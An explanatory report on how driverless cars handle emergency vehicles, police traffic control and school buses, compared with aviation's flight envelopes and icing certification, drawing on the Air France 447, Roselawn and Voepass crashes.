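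The records are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it happens. The city believes they undercount incidents, because an officer who is directing traffic cannot stop to write a report. They also lack a comparison with human drivers, who block fire engines too, as the driver of the rubbish truck did. But firefighters could get that driver to move within moments, whereas a driverless car often had to wait for a remote employee.

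### The Cruise crash of August 2023

On 17 August 2023, at 10:23 p.m., a Cruise car and a fire engine collided at the junction of Polk and Turk streets, according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*. The engine had its lights and siren on. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reports that an ambulance took away the car's only passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. KTVU describes the engine as hitting the car, while Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet* describes the car as hitting the engine.

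Cruise said buildings had hidden the fire engine until it was very close to the junction, and that the engine was in the oncoming lane and had gone through a red light. The car detected the risk and braked, but not in time, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes*.

All three circumstances are common when a fire engine crosses a city on an emergency call. A siren is useful because it can be heard around corners, and Cruise said its cars could detect sirens. A fire engine travelling at 40 km/h that comes into view 20 m from a junction reaches it in 1.8 seconds, while a car at the same speed needs about 1.9 seconds to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If the car starts to slow when the siren is 100 m from the junction, it has nine seconds before the engine arrives. However, echoes between buildings make it hard to tell where a siren is coming from,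 so a car that slows for every siren will often slow for an engine that never crosses its path.

Cruise voluntarily agreed with the DMV to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. Halving the fleet would roughly halve the number of encounters with fire engines, but it would not change how each car responded to them.

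### The patrol cars on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back northbound traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. They used a traffic break, a routine manoeuvre in which patrol cars slow or stop the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap to block the car. The Waymo then stayed back with the rest of the traffic.

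Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the highway patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. It also mentions a Waymo car that drove through a standoff the previous December while Los Angeles officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint.

A traffic break is hard for software to recognise because it may involve no cones, tape or hand signals. Drivers have to infer the instruction from the position of the patrol cars. The empty road beyond them also looks like a good way past a queue, as a closed lane can. The hesitation suggests that the car detected something unusual, but Waymo had not publicly explained the car's behaviour when Police1 reported on it.

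The attempt was one reason for the DMV's freeway order, and Waymo's November recall covers manual traffic control as well as closed lanes, according to The Straits Times.

### School buses and recall 25E084

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On an undivided road, this includes drivers coming the other way. The rule depends on a signal from another vehicle, so a map cannot show where it applies at a given moment.

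Waymo had a separate rule that its cars should not obstruct "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Such a car detected the bus correctly but gave priority to the wrong rule.

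| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first case Waymo knows of, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
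| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The recalled software cannot explain any incidents before its release in August, so there was probably more than one cause.

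Incidents also continued after the fix. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district complained that five of its 19 incidents came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured it about software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more violations between the update and late January 2026.

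One of the January incidents, on the 12th, had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fix could not have kept the Waymo car from passing, because the car had stopped correctly and the assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

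NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a minor site that cites the agency's filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that NHTSA found "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the same account.

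Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it did not end the problem. But the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it, so incidents may still have become less frequent. If 20 incidents happened in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and 21 in the roughly 36 school weeks since, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 74%. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is consistent with an improvement. But citations depend on bus cameras and local police, and schools were closed for part of that time.

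Waymo also says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, and points out that Austin's human drivers used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. But human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so to support that claim it would have to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo reports "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country, which is too vague to compare with violations in one city.

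Unlike fires, school runs happen at known hours, so Waymo could have avoided many of these encounters by limiting when its vehicles drove. Austin's school district asked it to stop driving during pickup and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused. A pause would have left riders without the service at busy times but protected children while Waymo found out whether its fix worked.

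### Training and hotlines

By June 2023, Waymo had trained 2,500 first responders in more than 100 sessions, including over 900 responders in San Francisco. The sessions covered how the cars react to lights and sirens, how to disconnect the power and how to reach the company. The city replied that the training did not address its current problems, and that separate courses for each company, with no industry standard, were a burden. One fire officer added that engine drivers could not be expected to put out cones or flares at every fire for driverless cars.

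Training helps firefighters deal with an automated vehicle that is already in the way, but it does little to keep the vehicle from getting there, and visiting crews may not have been trained.

Hotlines depend on the company having enough staff, as San Francisco's power failure showed. Under the state law AB 1777, companies have had to answer within 30 seconds since July 2026, but a quick answer does not guarantee that the car will move. On 25 April 2023, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck on a narrow street. A firefighter reached a Waymo employee through the car's speaker and explained where the car should go. The employee replied, "yes, I understand", but the car did not move.

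The California DMV rules adopted in April 2026 also require companies to give responders access to a manual override. A firefighter who knows how the override works and can leave other work to use it can then move the car without waiting for the company.

### Electronic do-not-enter zones

Under the same rules, local emergency officials can send companies an electronic boundary around an emergency. No driverless car may enter the area, and companies must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a boundary. Some of the rules took effect on adoption, and the DMV scheduled others for the following months.

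In October 2023, San Francisco's emergency department began sending automated vehicle companies the locations of active fires and the distance to keep from them. Each zone is temporarily removed from the vehicles' operational design domain, which works even if a car would not recognise the fire.

Zones cannot help in the first minutes of an emergency, because someone has to send the message first. If an official sends it four minutes after the first engine arrives, and the cars take two more minutes to leave, they have to rely on their own perception for six minutes. The city says a fire can double in size in one minute. Cars inside the zone also have to get out, possibly past hoses and people, and sometimes they might do less harm by staying where they are.

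A fixed zone also works poorly for a closure that moves. At parades and funeral processions, San Francisco's officers ride from junction to junction and stop traffic at each one. On Interstate 280, the patrol cars themselves formed the boundary of the closure. In such cases a company would need the officers' live positions, or a car that can interpret what they are doing.

The DMV's rules also let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what the citations lead to. Citations could at least provide some of the missing data on how often cars ignore officers, although an officer busy at a fire may not have time to write one.

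### Reading hand signals

Software typically reads a gesture by estimating the positions of a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in each camera frame and classifying how they move over time. A developer can measure the software's accuracy on recordings of people giving known signals, but this test does not measure how well it identifies the people whose signals the vehicle should follow.

Suppose a car observes 1,000 gestures in ordinary traffic, and 10 are instructions to drivers. The rest come from people hailing taxis, greeting friends or pointing. If the software recognises 95% of the instructions and mistakes 2% of the other gestures for instructions, it will report about 29 instructions, of which about a third are real. At a junction where the traffic lights are out and an officer stands in the middle, perhaps half of the gestures are instructions. About 98% of the instructions the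 same software reports there would be real.

A car can interpret a person's gestures much more easily if it recognises the scene. A uniform also helps, but a car that obeys only people in uniform will ignore a passer-by keeping traffic away from a crash, and a car that obeys everybody is easy to misdirect.

The car also has to determine whom a gesture is for, since an officer may be waving at the driver in the next lane. Human drivers can often settle this with eye contact or a nod, but an officer cannot easily tell whether a driverless car has interpreted the gesture correctly. Officers in San Francisco often stood in front of Cruise cars to hold them back, which kept the officers from moving on to the next junction.

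## Flight envelopes and icing limits in aviation

Aviation regulators were writing operating limits for aircraft decades before carmakers began writing ODDs. Although some driving conditions, such as a police officer's gestures, are hard to express as numbers, most aircraft limits are numerical and cover things like speed, load, altitude and the size of water droplets in a cloud. Even so, airliners have crashed because a limit left something out, and because pilots exceeded a limit they knew about.

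### The certified flight envelope

The flight envelope is the set of speeds and loads at which an aircraft may fly. Engineers draw it as a diagram with airspeed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. The load factor *n* is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1, or 1 g, in steady level flight and rises when the aircraft pulls up or turns. In a level turn at bank angle φ, it is 1/cos φ, so a 60° bank produces 2 g.

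The left edge of the diagram is the stall, where the wing can no longer produce enough lift. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the airspeed. If an aircraft stalls at speed *V_s* in level flight, the highest load factor it can reach at speed *V* is therefore

n_max = (V / V_s)².

An aircraft that stalls at 110 knots needs at least 110 × √2.5 ≈ 174 knots to reach 2.5 g. At lower speeds the wing stalls before the pilot can pull that hard. At higher speeds the strength of the structure sets the limit. US rules for transport aircraft require the structure to withstand a load factor in manoeuvres of at least

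n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000),

where *W* is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, and never less than 2.5. The formula gives exactly 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so 2.5 g is the figure for nearly all airliners. The bottom of the diagram is at −1 g for most speeds, and the right edge is the design dive speed.

The 2.5 g figure is a *limit load*, the highest load engineers expect in service. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent bending. It must also carry 1.5 times as much, or 3.75 g, for three seconds without breaking. This safety factor leaves room for weaker material, errors in the calculations and a pilot who pulls slightly too hard.

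The flight manual translates the diagram into limits the crew can use, including a maximum operating speed well below the dive speed. An alarm warns the crew if the aircraft flies too fast, and on many types a "stick shaker" vibrates the control column shortly before a stall. Some aircraft also have a "stick pusher" that forces the nose down, though a pilot can pull against it.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers between the pilot's controls and the wing can block a command. In an Airbus's usual mode, called normal law, pulling the stick all the way back produces at most 2.5 g, and the computers keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall. They also limit the bank to 67°, close to the angle at which a level turn takes 2.5 g. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it. In the terms the NTSB used for Tesla's Autopilot,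 Airbus's limit is a hard constraint and Boeing's is somewhere between hard and soft.

### Air France 447

All these protections depend on measurements. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, *p_t*. The computers subtract the pressure of the surrounding air, *p_s*, and calculate the speed from the difference and the air's density *ρ*:

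V = √(2(p_t − p_s) / ρ).

Airspeed instruments calculate speed from the difference between the pressure in a forward-facing tube and that of the surrounding air, with a correction for the compression of the air at cruising speed. If ice blocks the tube's opening and the pressure inside drains away, the difference collapses. In one case, the speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had hardly slowed. That drop corresponds to a fall in the measured pressure difference to roughly 5% of its earlier value.

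The A330 has three pitot probes so that its computers can compare their readings and reject one that differs from the others. But all three probes were the same type and in the same cloud, and they failed at almost the same time. Without a reliable speed reading, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, which does not prevent a stall. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the stall protection did not. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false reading, and all 228 people on board died.

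The French accident investigators, BEA, also described a confusing stall warning. The computers treated measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was deepest in the stall, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall.

Withdrawing the protection was defensible, because a computer acting on a false speed reading could put an aircraft into a dive. But it left a surprised crew to do by hand what the software had been doing. A driverless car whose sensors ice over has no crew, so its developer has to plan a fallback that works without those sensors.

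The probes had met the certification standard of their time, but according to BEA, that standard did not represent the conditions that aircraft meet at high altitude.

### The icing envelope of Appendix C

Supercooled water droplets in a cloud stay liquid well below 0 °C and freeze when they hit an aircraft. The ice adds drag and weight and reduces lift, which moves the left edge of the flight envelope to higher speeds. If ice takes away 20% of the wing's maximum lift, the stall speed is multiplied by 1/√0.8, an increase of about 12%. An aircraft that stalled at 110 knots would then stall at 123 knots.

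To get approval for flight in icing, a manufacturer must show that its aircraft can operate safely in a standard set of clouds. For transport aircraft in the US, which are covered by Part 25, FAA's *Appendix C* (2022) defines these clouds by liquid water content, droplet size and temperature, with further limits on altitude. The distances and altitudes below also appear in *Research on Airworthiness Requirements of Supercooled Large Drop Icing Protection for Aircraft* (2016).

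| | Continuous maximum (layer clouds) | Intermittent maximum (heaped clouds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effective droplet diameter | 15–40 µm | 15–50 µm |
| Liquid water | Up to 0.8 g/m³ | Up to about 2.9 g/m³ |
| Temperature | 0 to −30 °C | 0 to −30 °C, with a possible extension to −40 °C |
| Altitude | Up to 22,000 ft | 4,000–22,000 ft |
| Standard width of the cloud | 17.4 nautical miles | 2.6 nautical miles |

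The limits depend on each other, as in ISO's rule that allows a lower speed in rain. In a layer cloud at 0 °C, the envelope includes up to 0.8 g of water per cubic metre for 15 µm droplets, but only about 0.15 g for 40 µm droplets. Cloud width matters because ice builds up over time. At 200 knots, an aircraft crosses the wide cloud in a little over five minutes and the narrow one in 47 seconds.

Droplet size determines where the ice forms. Small droplets mostly follow the air around the wing, and those that hit it do so near the front edge. Many turboprops protect this strip with de-icing boots, rubber sheets that inflate and crack the ice off. Larger drops have too much momentum to follow the air, so they strike further back. The distance a drop travels before the air turns it grows roughly with the square of its diameter, at least for small drops. By that rule, a drop ten times as wide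 travels 100 times as far, and it carries 1,000 times as much water. Some of that water can run back behind the boots before it freezes.

Half of the water in a cloud is in droplets larger than the mean effective diameter, but this single figure for droplet size does not show how much larger. Two clouds can therefore both measure 30 µm even though only one contains some drizzle.

### American Eagle 4184

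On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Indianapolis to Chicago. Because of traffic at Chicago, controllers held it at 10,000 feet over Roselawn, Indiana, in icing conditions. The cloud contained drizzle and rain drops larger than those in Appendix C. The crew had partly extended the flaps, which lowered the nose and exposed more of the wing's upper surface to the drops. The ice protection was working, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hazardous Ice*, but a ridge of ice built up behind the boots.

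Controllers then cleared the aircraft down to 8,000 feet. During the descent a warning sounded because the aircraft was too fast for its flaps, and the copilot retracted them. The wing's angle to the airflow began to increase. The air separated from the right wing behind the ridge, the autopilot disconnected, and the control column swung all the way to the right. The aircraft rolled over and dived into a field, killing all 68 people on board.

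The column moved because a direct mechanical link connects it to the ATR's ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. Normally the air pushes a deflected aileron back towards the middle. When the ice disturbed the flow, the force reversed and pulled the aileron further out, which engineers call a hinge moment reversal. The autopilot had been holding the aileron in place, so the pilots did not feel the force until it disconnected.

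In *Failures of Aircraft Maker, French and American Civil Aviation Authorities* (1996), the NTSB attributed the crash to failures by ATR and by the French and American authorities. It found that ATR had not adequately informed airlines of what it already knew about the effects of freezing rain and drizzle, that France had supervised the design poorly, and that the FAA's icing requirements did not account for conditions outside Appendix C. The French authority and ATR petitioned for reconsideration. According to the NTSB's response, American Eagle objected to the French petition, and the pilots' union ALPA supported the original report.

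In an earlier accident, in October 1987, an ATR 42, the smaller sister model, iced up while climbing out of Milan, rolled from side to side through more than 100° and crashed, killing 37 people. The Italian investigation had already raised questions about the aircraft's certification for prolonged icing, according to a review of ATR icing accidents by CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre.

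Strictly speaking, flight 4184 was outside the conditions for which ATR had demonstrated its ice protection. But the approval allowed flight in icing, and the crew had no instrument to measure the size of the water drops. In the terms used for cars, the declared domain was larger than what the system could handle. Better discipline would not have solved this, because the crew had no clear limit to obey.

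After the crash, ATR extended the boots further back and modified the ailerons to weaken the reversal. These changes let the aircraft handle a wider range of conditions. Changing the certification rules took much longer.

### Three options for large drops

In December 1997, the FAA (1997) asked an advisory committee to define an icing environment that included supercooled large drops, and to propose requirements for aircraft either to leave such conditions safely or to fly in them without restriction. In June 2010, the FAA proposed a rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2010), that also covered ice crystals, which had blocked the Air France probes. The final rule appeared in November 2014 and took effect on 5 January 2015, more than 20 years after Roselawn.

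The rule added Appendix O, which covers freezing drizzle and freezing rain. It describes these conditions by altitude, temperature, water content and cloud extent, but replaces the single droplet size with a distribution of water across all drop sizes. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of the US rules, the median diameter in Appendix O may be above or below 40 µm, so a cloud with an ordinary median diameter and a few very large drops now counts as a separate condition.

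Section 25.1420, the text of which is in FAA's *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022), gives manufacturers three options:

- *Detect and leave.* The aircraft must have a means of detecting any Appendix O conditions, and must then be able to fly safely while it leaves all icing conditions.
- *Operate in a part of Appendix O.* The manufacturer chooses the part, for example freezing drizzle but not freezing rain. The aircraft must detect when conditions go beyond it and must be able to leave safely.
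- *Operate in all of Appendix O.*

The section applies to aircraft under 60,000 pounds and to any aircraft whose controls, like the ATR's, transmit aerodynamic forces back to the pilot. Manufacturers must analyse the ice protection and then verify the analysis by one or more methods. They can use icing tunnels, fly behind a tanker that sprays water, glue artificial ice made of wood or epoxy to the wing, or fly in search of natural icing.

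The option to detect and leave requires a lot of evidence, even though it resembles an exclusion. In *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, the US aerospace industry association AIA points out that a manufacturer must show that the aircraft can exit safely after an unintended encounter, and so must work out which ice shapes would form in conditions the aircraft is supposed to avoid. A manufacturer can instead rely on the safety record of a large fleet of similar aircraft, but AIA says this is difficult for makers of small fleets and impossible for novel designs.

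UL's rule that developers of driverless cars must justify their exclusions follows the same logic. The aviation rule is stricter in that the aircraft must be able to leave *all* icing, not just the large drops, because the ice it has already collected stays on the wing. The equivalent for a car would be to show that it can still drive away after wet snow has covered its sensors.

The new section did not require airlines to replace their existing aircraft. ATRs certified under Appendix C continued to fly, with instructions to leave severe icing at once.

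### Voepass 2283

An ATR 72-500 of the Brazilian airline Voepass took off from Cascavel for São Paulo on 9 August 2024 with 62 people on board. CENIPA's final report, published on 23 July 2026, leaves little doubt that the aircraft's limits were known. ATR's cold-weather manual ruled out flight in severe icing, and the weather documents the crew received forecast severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet. The airline planned the flight at 17,000 feet anyway, and the pilots accepted the plan.

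The aircraft's airframe de-icing system, which operates the boots, was also faulty. Airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order if they follow a *minimum equipment list*, which sets extra limits for each fault. This is aviation's version of the restricted operational domain that Colwell and colleagues proposed for cars. On this flight it worked for one fault out of three:

| Fault | Limit that should have followed | What happened |
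|---|---|---|
| One of two air-conditioning units | Cruise no higher than 17,000 feet | The airline planned the flight at 17,000 feet |
| Copilot's windscreen wiper | No departure if rain is forecast within an hour of take-off or landing | The aircraft departed although the forecast included rain |
| Airframe de-icing | Leave and avoid icing conditions | Nobody had recorded the fault, so the airline applied no limit |

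The limits also affected each other. With only one air-conditioning unit, the aircraft could not fly above the icing layer, so it could avoid the layer only by staying below it.

Voepass crews had seen the de-icing system fail on several earlier flights, and the same two pilots had seen it fail on the flight just before. CENIPA describes a culture, encouraged by the company, in which crews told mechanics about faults without writing them in the logbook, because a written fault could ground the aircraft. Restricting an operating domain to account for faults depends on a complete record of them. A driverless car could record its own faults automatically, but its company would still have to act on them.

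The cockpit recordings and flight data give the following sequence, in universal time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:15 | The aircraft detects ice. The crew switches on the airframe de-icing, which fails 39 seconds later, and switches it off |
| 15:16 | The copilot remarks that they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid icing. The captain does not reply |
| 15:22 | The aircraft levels off at 17,000 feet |
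| 15:24–16:18 | Eight "cruise speed low" advisories appear |
| 16:17 | The crew switches the de-icing back on, and it fails again 77 seconds later |
| 16:19 | A "degraded performance" alert appears. A controller asks the crew to stay at 17,000 feet because of other traffic, and they agree |
| About 16:21 | An "increase speed" alert appears, and the stall warning follows 13 seconds later |
| 16:22 | The aircraft hits the ground in the town of Vinhedo after five turns in a flat spin |

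The crew never asked for an immediate descent or declared an emergency. When the stall warning came, they pulled the nose up, which deepened the stall. All 62 people on board died.

The aircraft could have left the icing layer, according to Jovem Pan's coverage of the report's presentation, *Cenipa divulga relatório sobre acidente da Voepass*. The French authority had reached a similar conclusion about earlier ATR cases in 2005, when it had found no case in which a crew that followed the procedures would have been unable to continue safely. The authority was defending an aircraft it had certified, and it had contested the NTSB's findings on Roselawn. But the copilot's remark about 11,000 feet, 66 minutes before the crash, supports the same view of this flight. The written limit was right, and the airline and the crew operated outside it.

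### A monitor that measures drag

The Voepass aircraft carried two kinds of ice monitor. One was a small probe whose vibration frequency changes when ice forms on it. After each detection, it heats itself for seven seconds and starts again. The probe detected no ice for about 41 minutes of the cruise, while the other monitor gave five advisories. CENIPA thinks ice may have been building up too slowly for the probe to detect it between heatings.

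The other monitor, called aircraft performance monitoring (APM), does not try to measure ice or droplets. It calculates how much drag the aircraft should have and how fast it should be flying, and compares both with what the aircraft is doing. ATR developed APM after crews had repeatedly failed to recognise severe icing, and Europe's regulator made it mandatory in 2009. In the version on the Voepass aircraft, it used these thresholds:

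| Message | Drag above the expected value | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed low | 10% | 10 knots below the expected speed |
| Degraded performance | 22%, or 28% | 20 knots below the expected speed, or 15 knots |
| Increase speed | 22% | 10 knots above the minimum manoeuvring speed in icing |

Each message requires both excess drag and a drop in speed. On the accident flight, excess drag passed 22% about 28 seconds before speed had dropped far enough to trigger the degraded performance alert. When the alert came, drag was 27% too high and the stall warning was 1 minute 42 seconds away. A descent to 11,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute would have taken four minutes, although the aircraft would have begun to regain speed as soon as it started down.

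The same pilots had responded to these alerts on the previous flight. They asked to descend from 16,000 to 14,000 feet because of ice, and the alerts stopped after two and a half minutes. On the accident flight, they showed no sign of noticing them. CENIPA found that Voepass crews habitually cruised too high for their aircraft to reach the expected speed. The speed condition was therefore almost always met, and a small rise in drag was enough to trigger the lowest-level advisory. Crews saw it so often that they stopped treating it as a sign of ice. Driving monitors have a similar false alarm problem, but here the airline's own way of flying produced most of the unhelpful alarms.

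ATR has since revised the software so that all the speed thresholds depend on the margin above the minimum speed. When its engineers ran the data from the accident flight through the new version, it gave fewer low-level advisories and an additional degraded performance alert about 27 minutes before the real one, which would have left ample time to descend. The simulation can't show that the crew would have responded, but fewer routine advisories should make the serious alerts easier to notice.

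CENIPA lists 19 factors in the Voepass crash and concluded that 15 contributed, but it left the other four undetermined. News reports, including The Straits Times' *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash*, gave all 19 as causes. One of the four undetermined factors is the design of the increase speed alert, which ATR classified as a "caution" rather than a more urgent "warning". CENIPA asked Europe's regulator to have ATR reconsider this classification.

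The technical investigation is complete, but other proceedings were still open when the report came out. The federal police expected to finish a criminal inquiry in August 2026, according to Último Segundo's *Falhas de manutenção e pilotagem derrubaram avião em Vinhedo* (2026). Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, said its review of the recommendations could take up to 120 days, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Voepass operou aviões com falhas sem correção definitiva antes de acidente*. ANAC had suspended the airline's operations in March 2025.

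### How road ODDs compare

Aviation's limits are easier to test because they use physical variables. An engineer can set an icing tunnel to a liquid water content of 0.5 g/m³, a droplet diameter of 20 µm and a temperature of −10 °C, and engineers elsewhere can repeat the test. An ODD can also define "moderate rain" by a number, but AVSC warned that the number may only be a proxy for how much the rain obscures the sensors.

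The advantage is smaller during a flight. ATR's manual defines severe icing as icing that exceeds what the protection equipment can handle, which is as circular as excluding weather that affects a car's performance. The manual makes the definition usable by adding visible signs, such as ice over half of an unheated side window. Car developers could similarly use signs that a car can measure, such as its lidar's range and how much its wheels slip, since it may be unable to measure rainfall.

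Certification is more independent in aviation, where every manufacturer must meet the same Appendix C. Automated-vehicle companies write their own ODDs and, under UL 4600, choose their own risk targets. A common standard makes it harder to draw the limits around what a product already does well. But an error in the standard affects every aircraft type, and the one in Appendix C took two decades to correct. Oversight of the operator can also fail. By ANAC's measure, which adjusts for the number of take-offs, the Voepass group accounted for 82% of the findings against Brazil's main airlines in 2023. ANAC grounded individual aircraft 24 times that year, but the airline kept operating.

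Aircraft and automated cars both need time and space to reach safety after they detect that they have left their operating limits. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to show that it can keep flying while it leaves the dangerous conditions. A car can stop, which tempts developers to treat stopping as enough, even on a railway crossing or beside rising water. Aviation's requirement to show a safe way out from the degraded state would also be useful for cars.

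Koopman and Widen contrast driverless cars with aircraft, which have a pilot to keep them out of extreme weather. But the Voepass crash shows that even a trained crew is not a dependable safeguard, since both pilots were qualified and had completed the required icing training. Software that declares an exit at a given threshold will do so on every trip, and conversation cannot distract it. However, people at the company still make decisions, and dispatchers can send vehicles into a forecast storm.

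Investigators also learn more from each crash in aviation. CENIPA's public 258-page report gives the thresholds and timing of every alert. The investigators also compared the crash with ordinary operations, using data from more than 123,000 flights, 15,365 of them by Voepass, and found that the airline's aircraft triggered unusually many alerts. The NTSB investigates some road crashes in similar depth, but outsiders rarely have data on the trips on which an automated car met the same condition without incident.

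### Why road scenes have no equivalent of Appendix C

The comparison with aviation is limited because road conditions involve many more variables. Appendix C uses three main variables, and Appendix O added the distribution of drop sizes. The Volkswagen-led taxonomy of road conditions has 232 concepts, not counting anything that moves. The icing rules at first omitted an important variable even though they had so few, so it would be surprising if a road taxonomy had omitted none.

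Danger also varies more regularly with the variables in aviation than in driving. Ice formation follows physical laws, and a small change in temperature or droplet size usually changes the ice only slightly, although near a threshold the effect on the aircraft can be sudden. Engineers can therefore search the envelope for its worst points. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires manufacturers to use the most critical ice accretion for each phase of flight, so an aircraft that copes with that shape should cope with the others in the envelope. Nobody knows how to find the most critical street scene, and a network that recognises pedestrians in heavy rain may miss one in front of an unusual mural, the kind of mismatch that Ryan and McDermid warned about.

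For the same reason, perception has no equivalent of the 1.5 safety factor. A developer can test a car in 1.5 times the permitted rainfall but cannot multiply the difficulty of a funeral procession by 1.5.

Aircraft systems that rely on neural networks, such as the runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested, have this problem too. The problem therefore affects perception rather than physical limits, in aircraft as well as road vehicles.

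Some road limits are physical in this sense. Stopping distance depends mainly on speed, grip, slope and reaction time, so a developer could treat it like a flight envelope. At 30 km/h on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.5, one of the port-city taxis needs about 7 m to brake, plus 4 m if the software takes half a second to react. With a safety factor of 1.5, the taxi would have to detect obstacles reliably at 17 m to be allowed to drive at that speed, and a regulator could test both the braking and the factor. The calculation cannot show whether the network will recognise the horse in front of the hearse at that distance.
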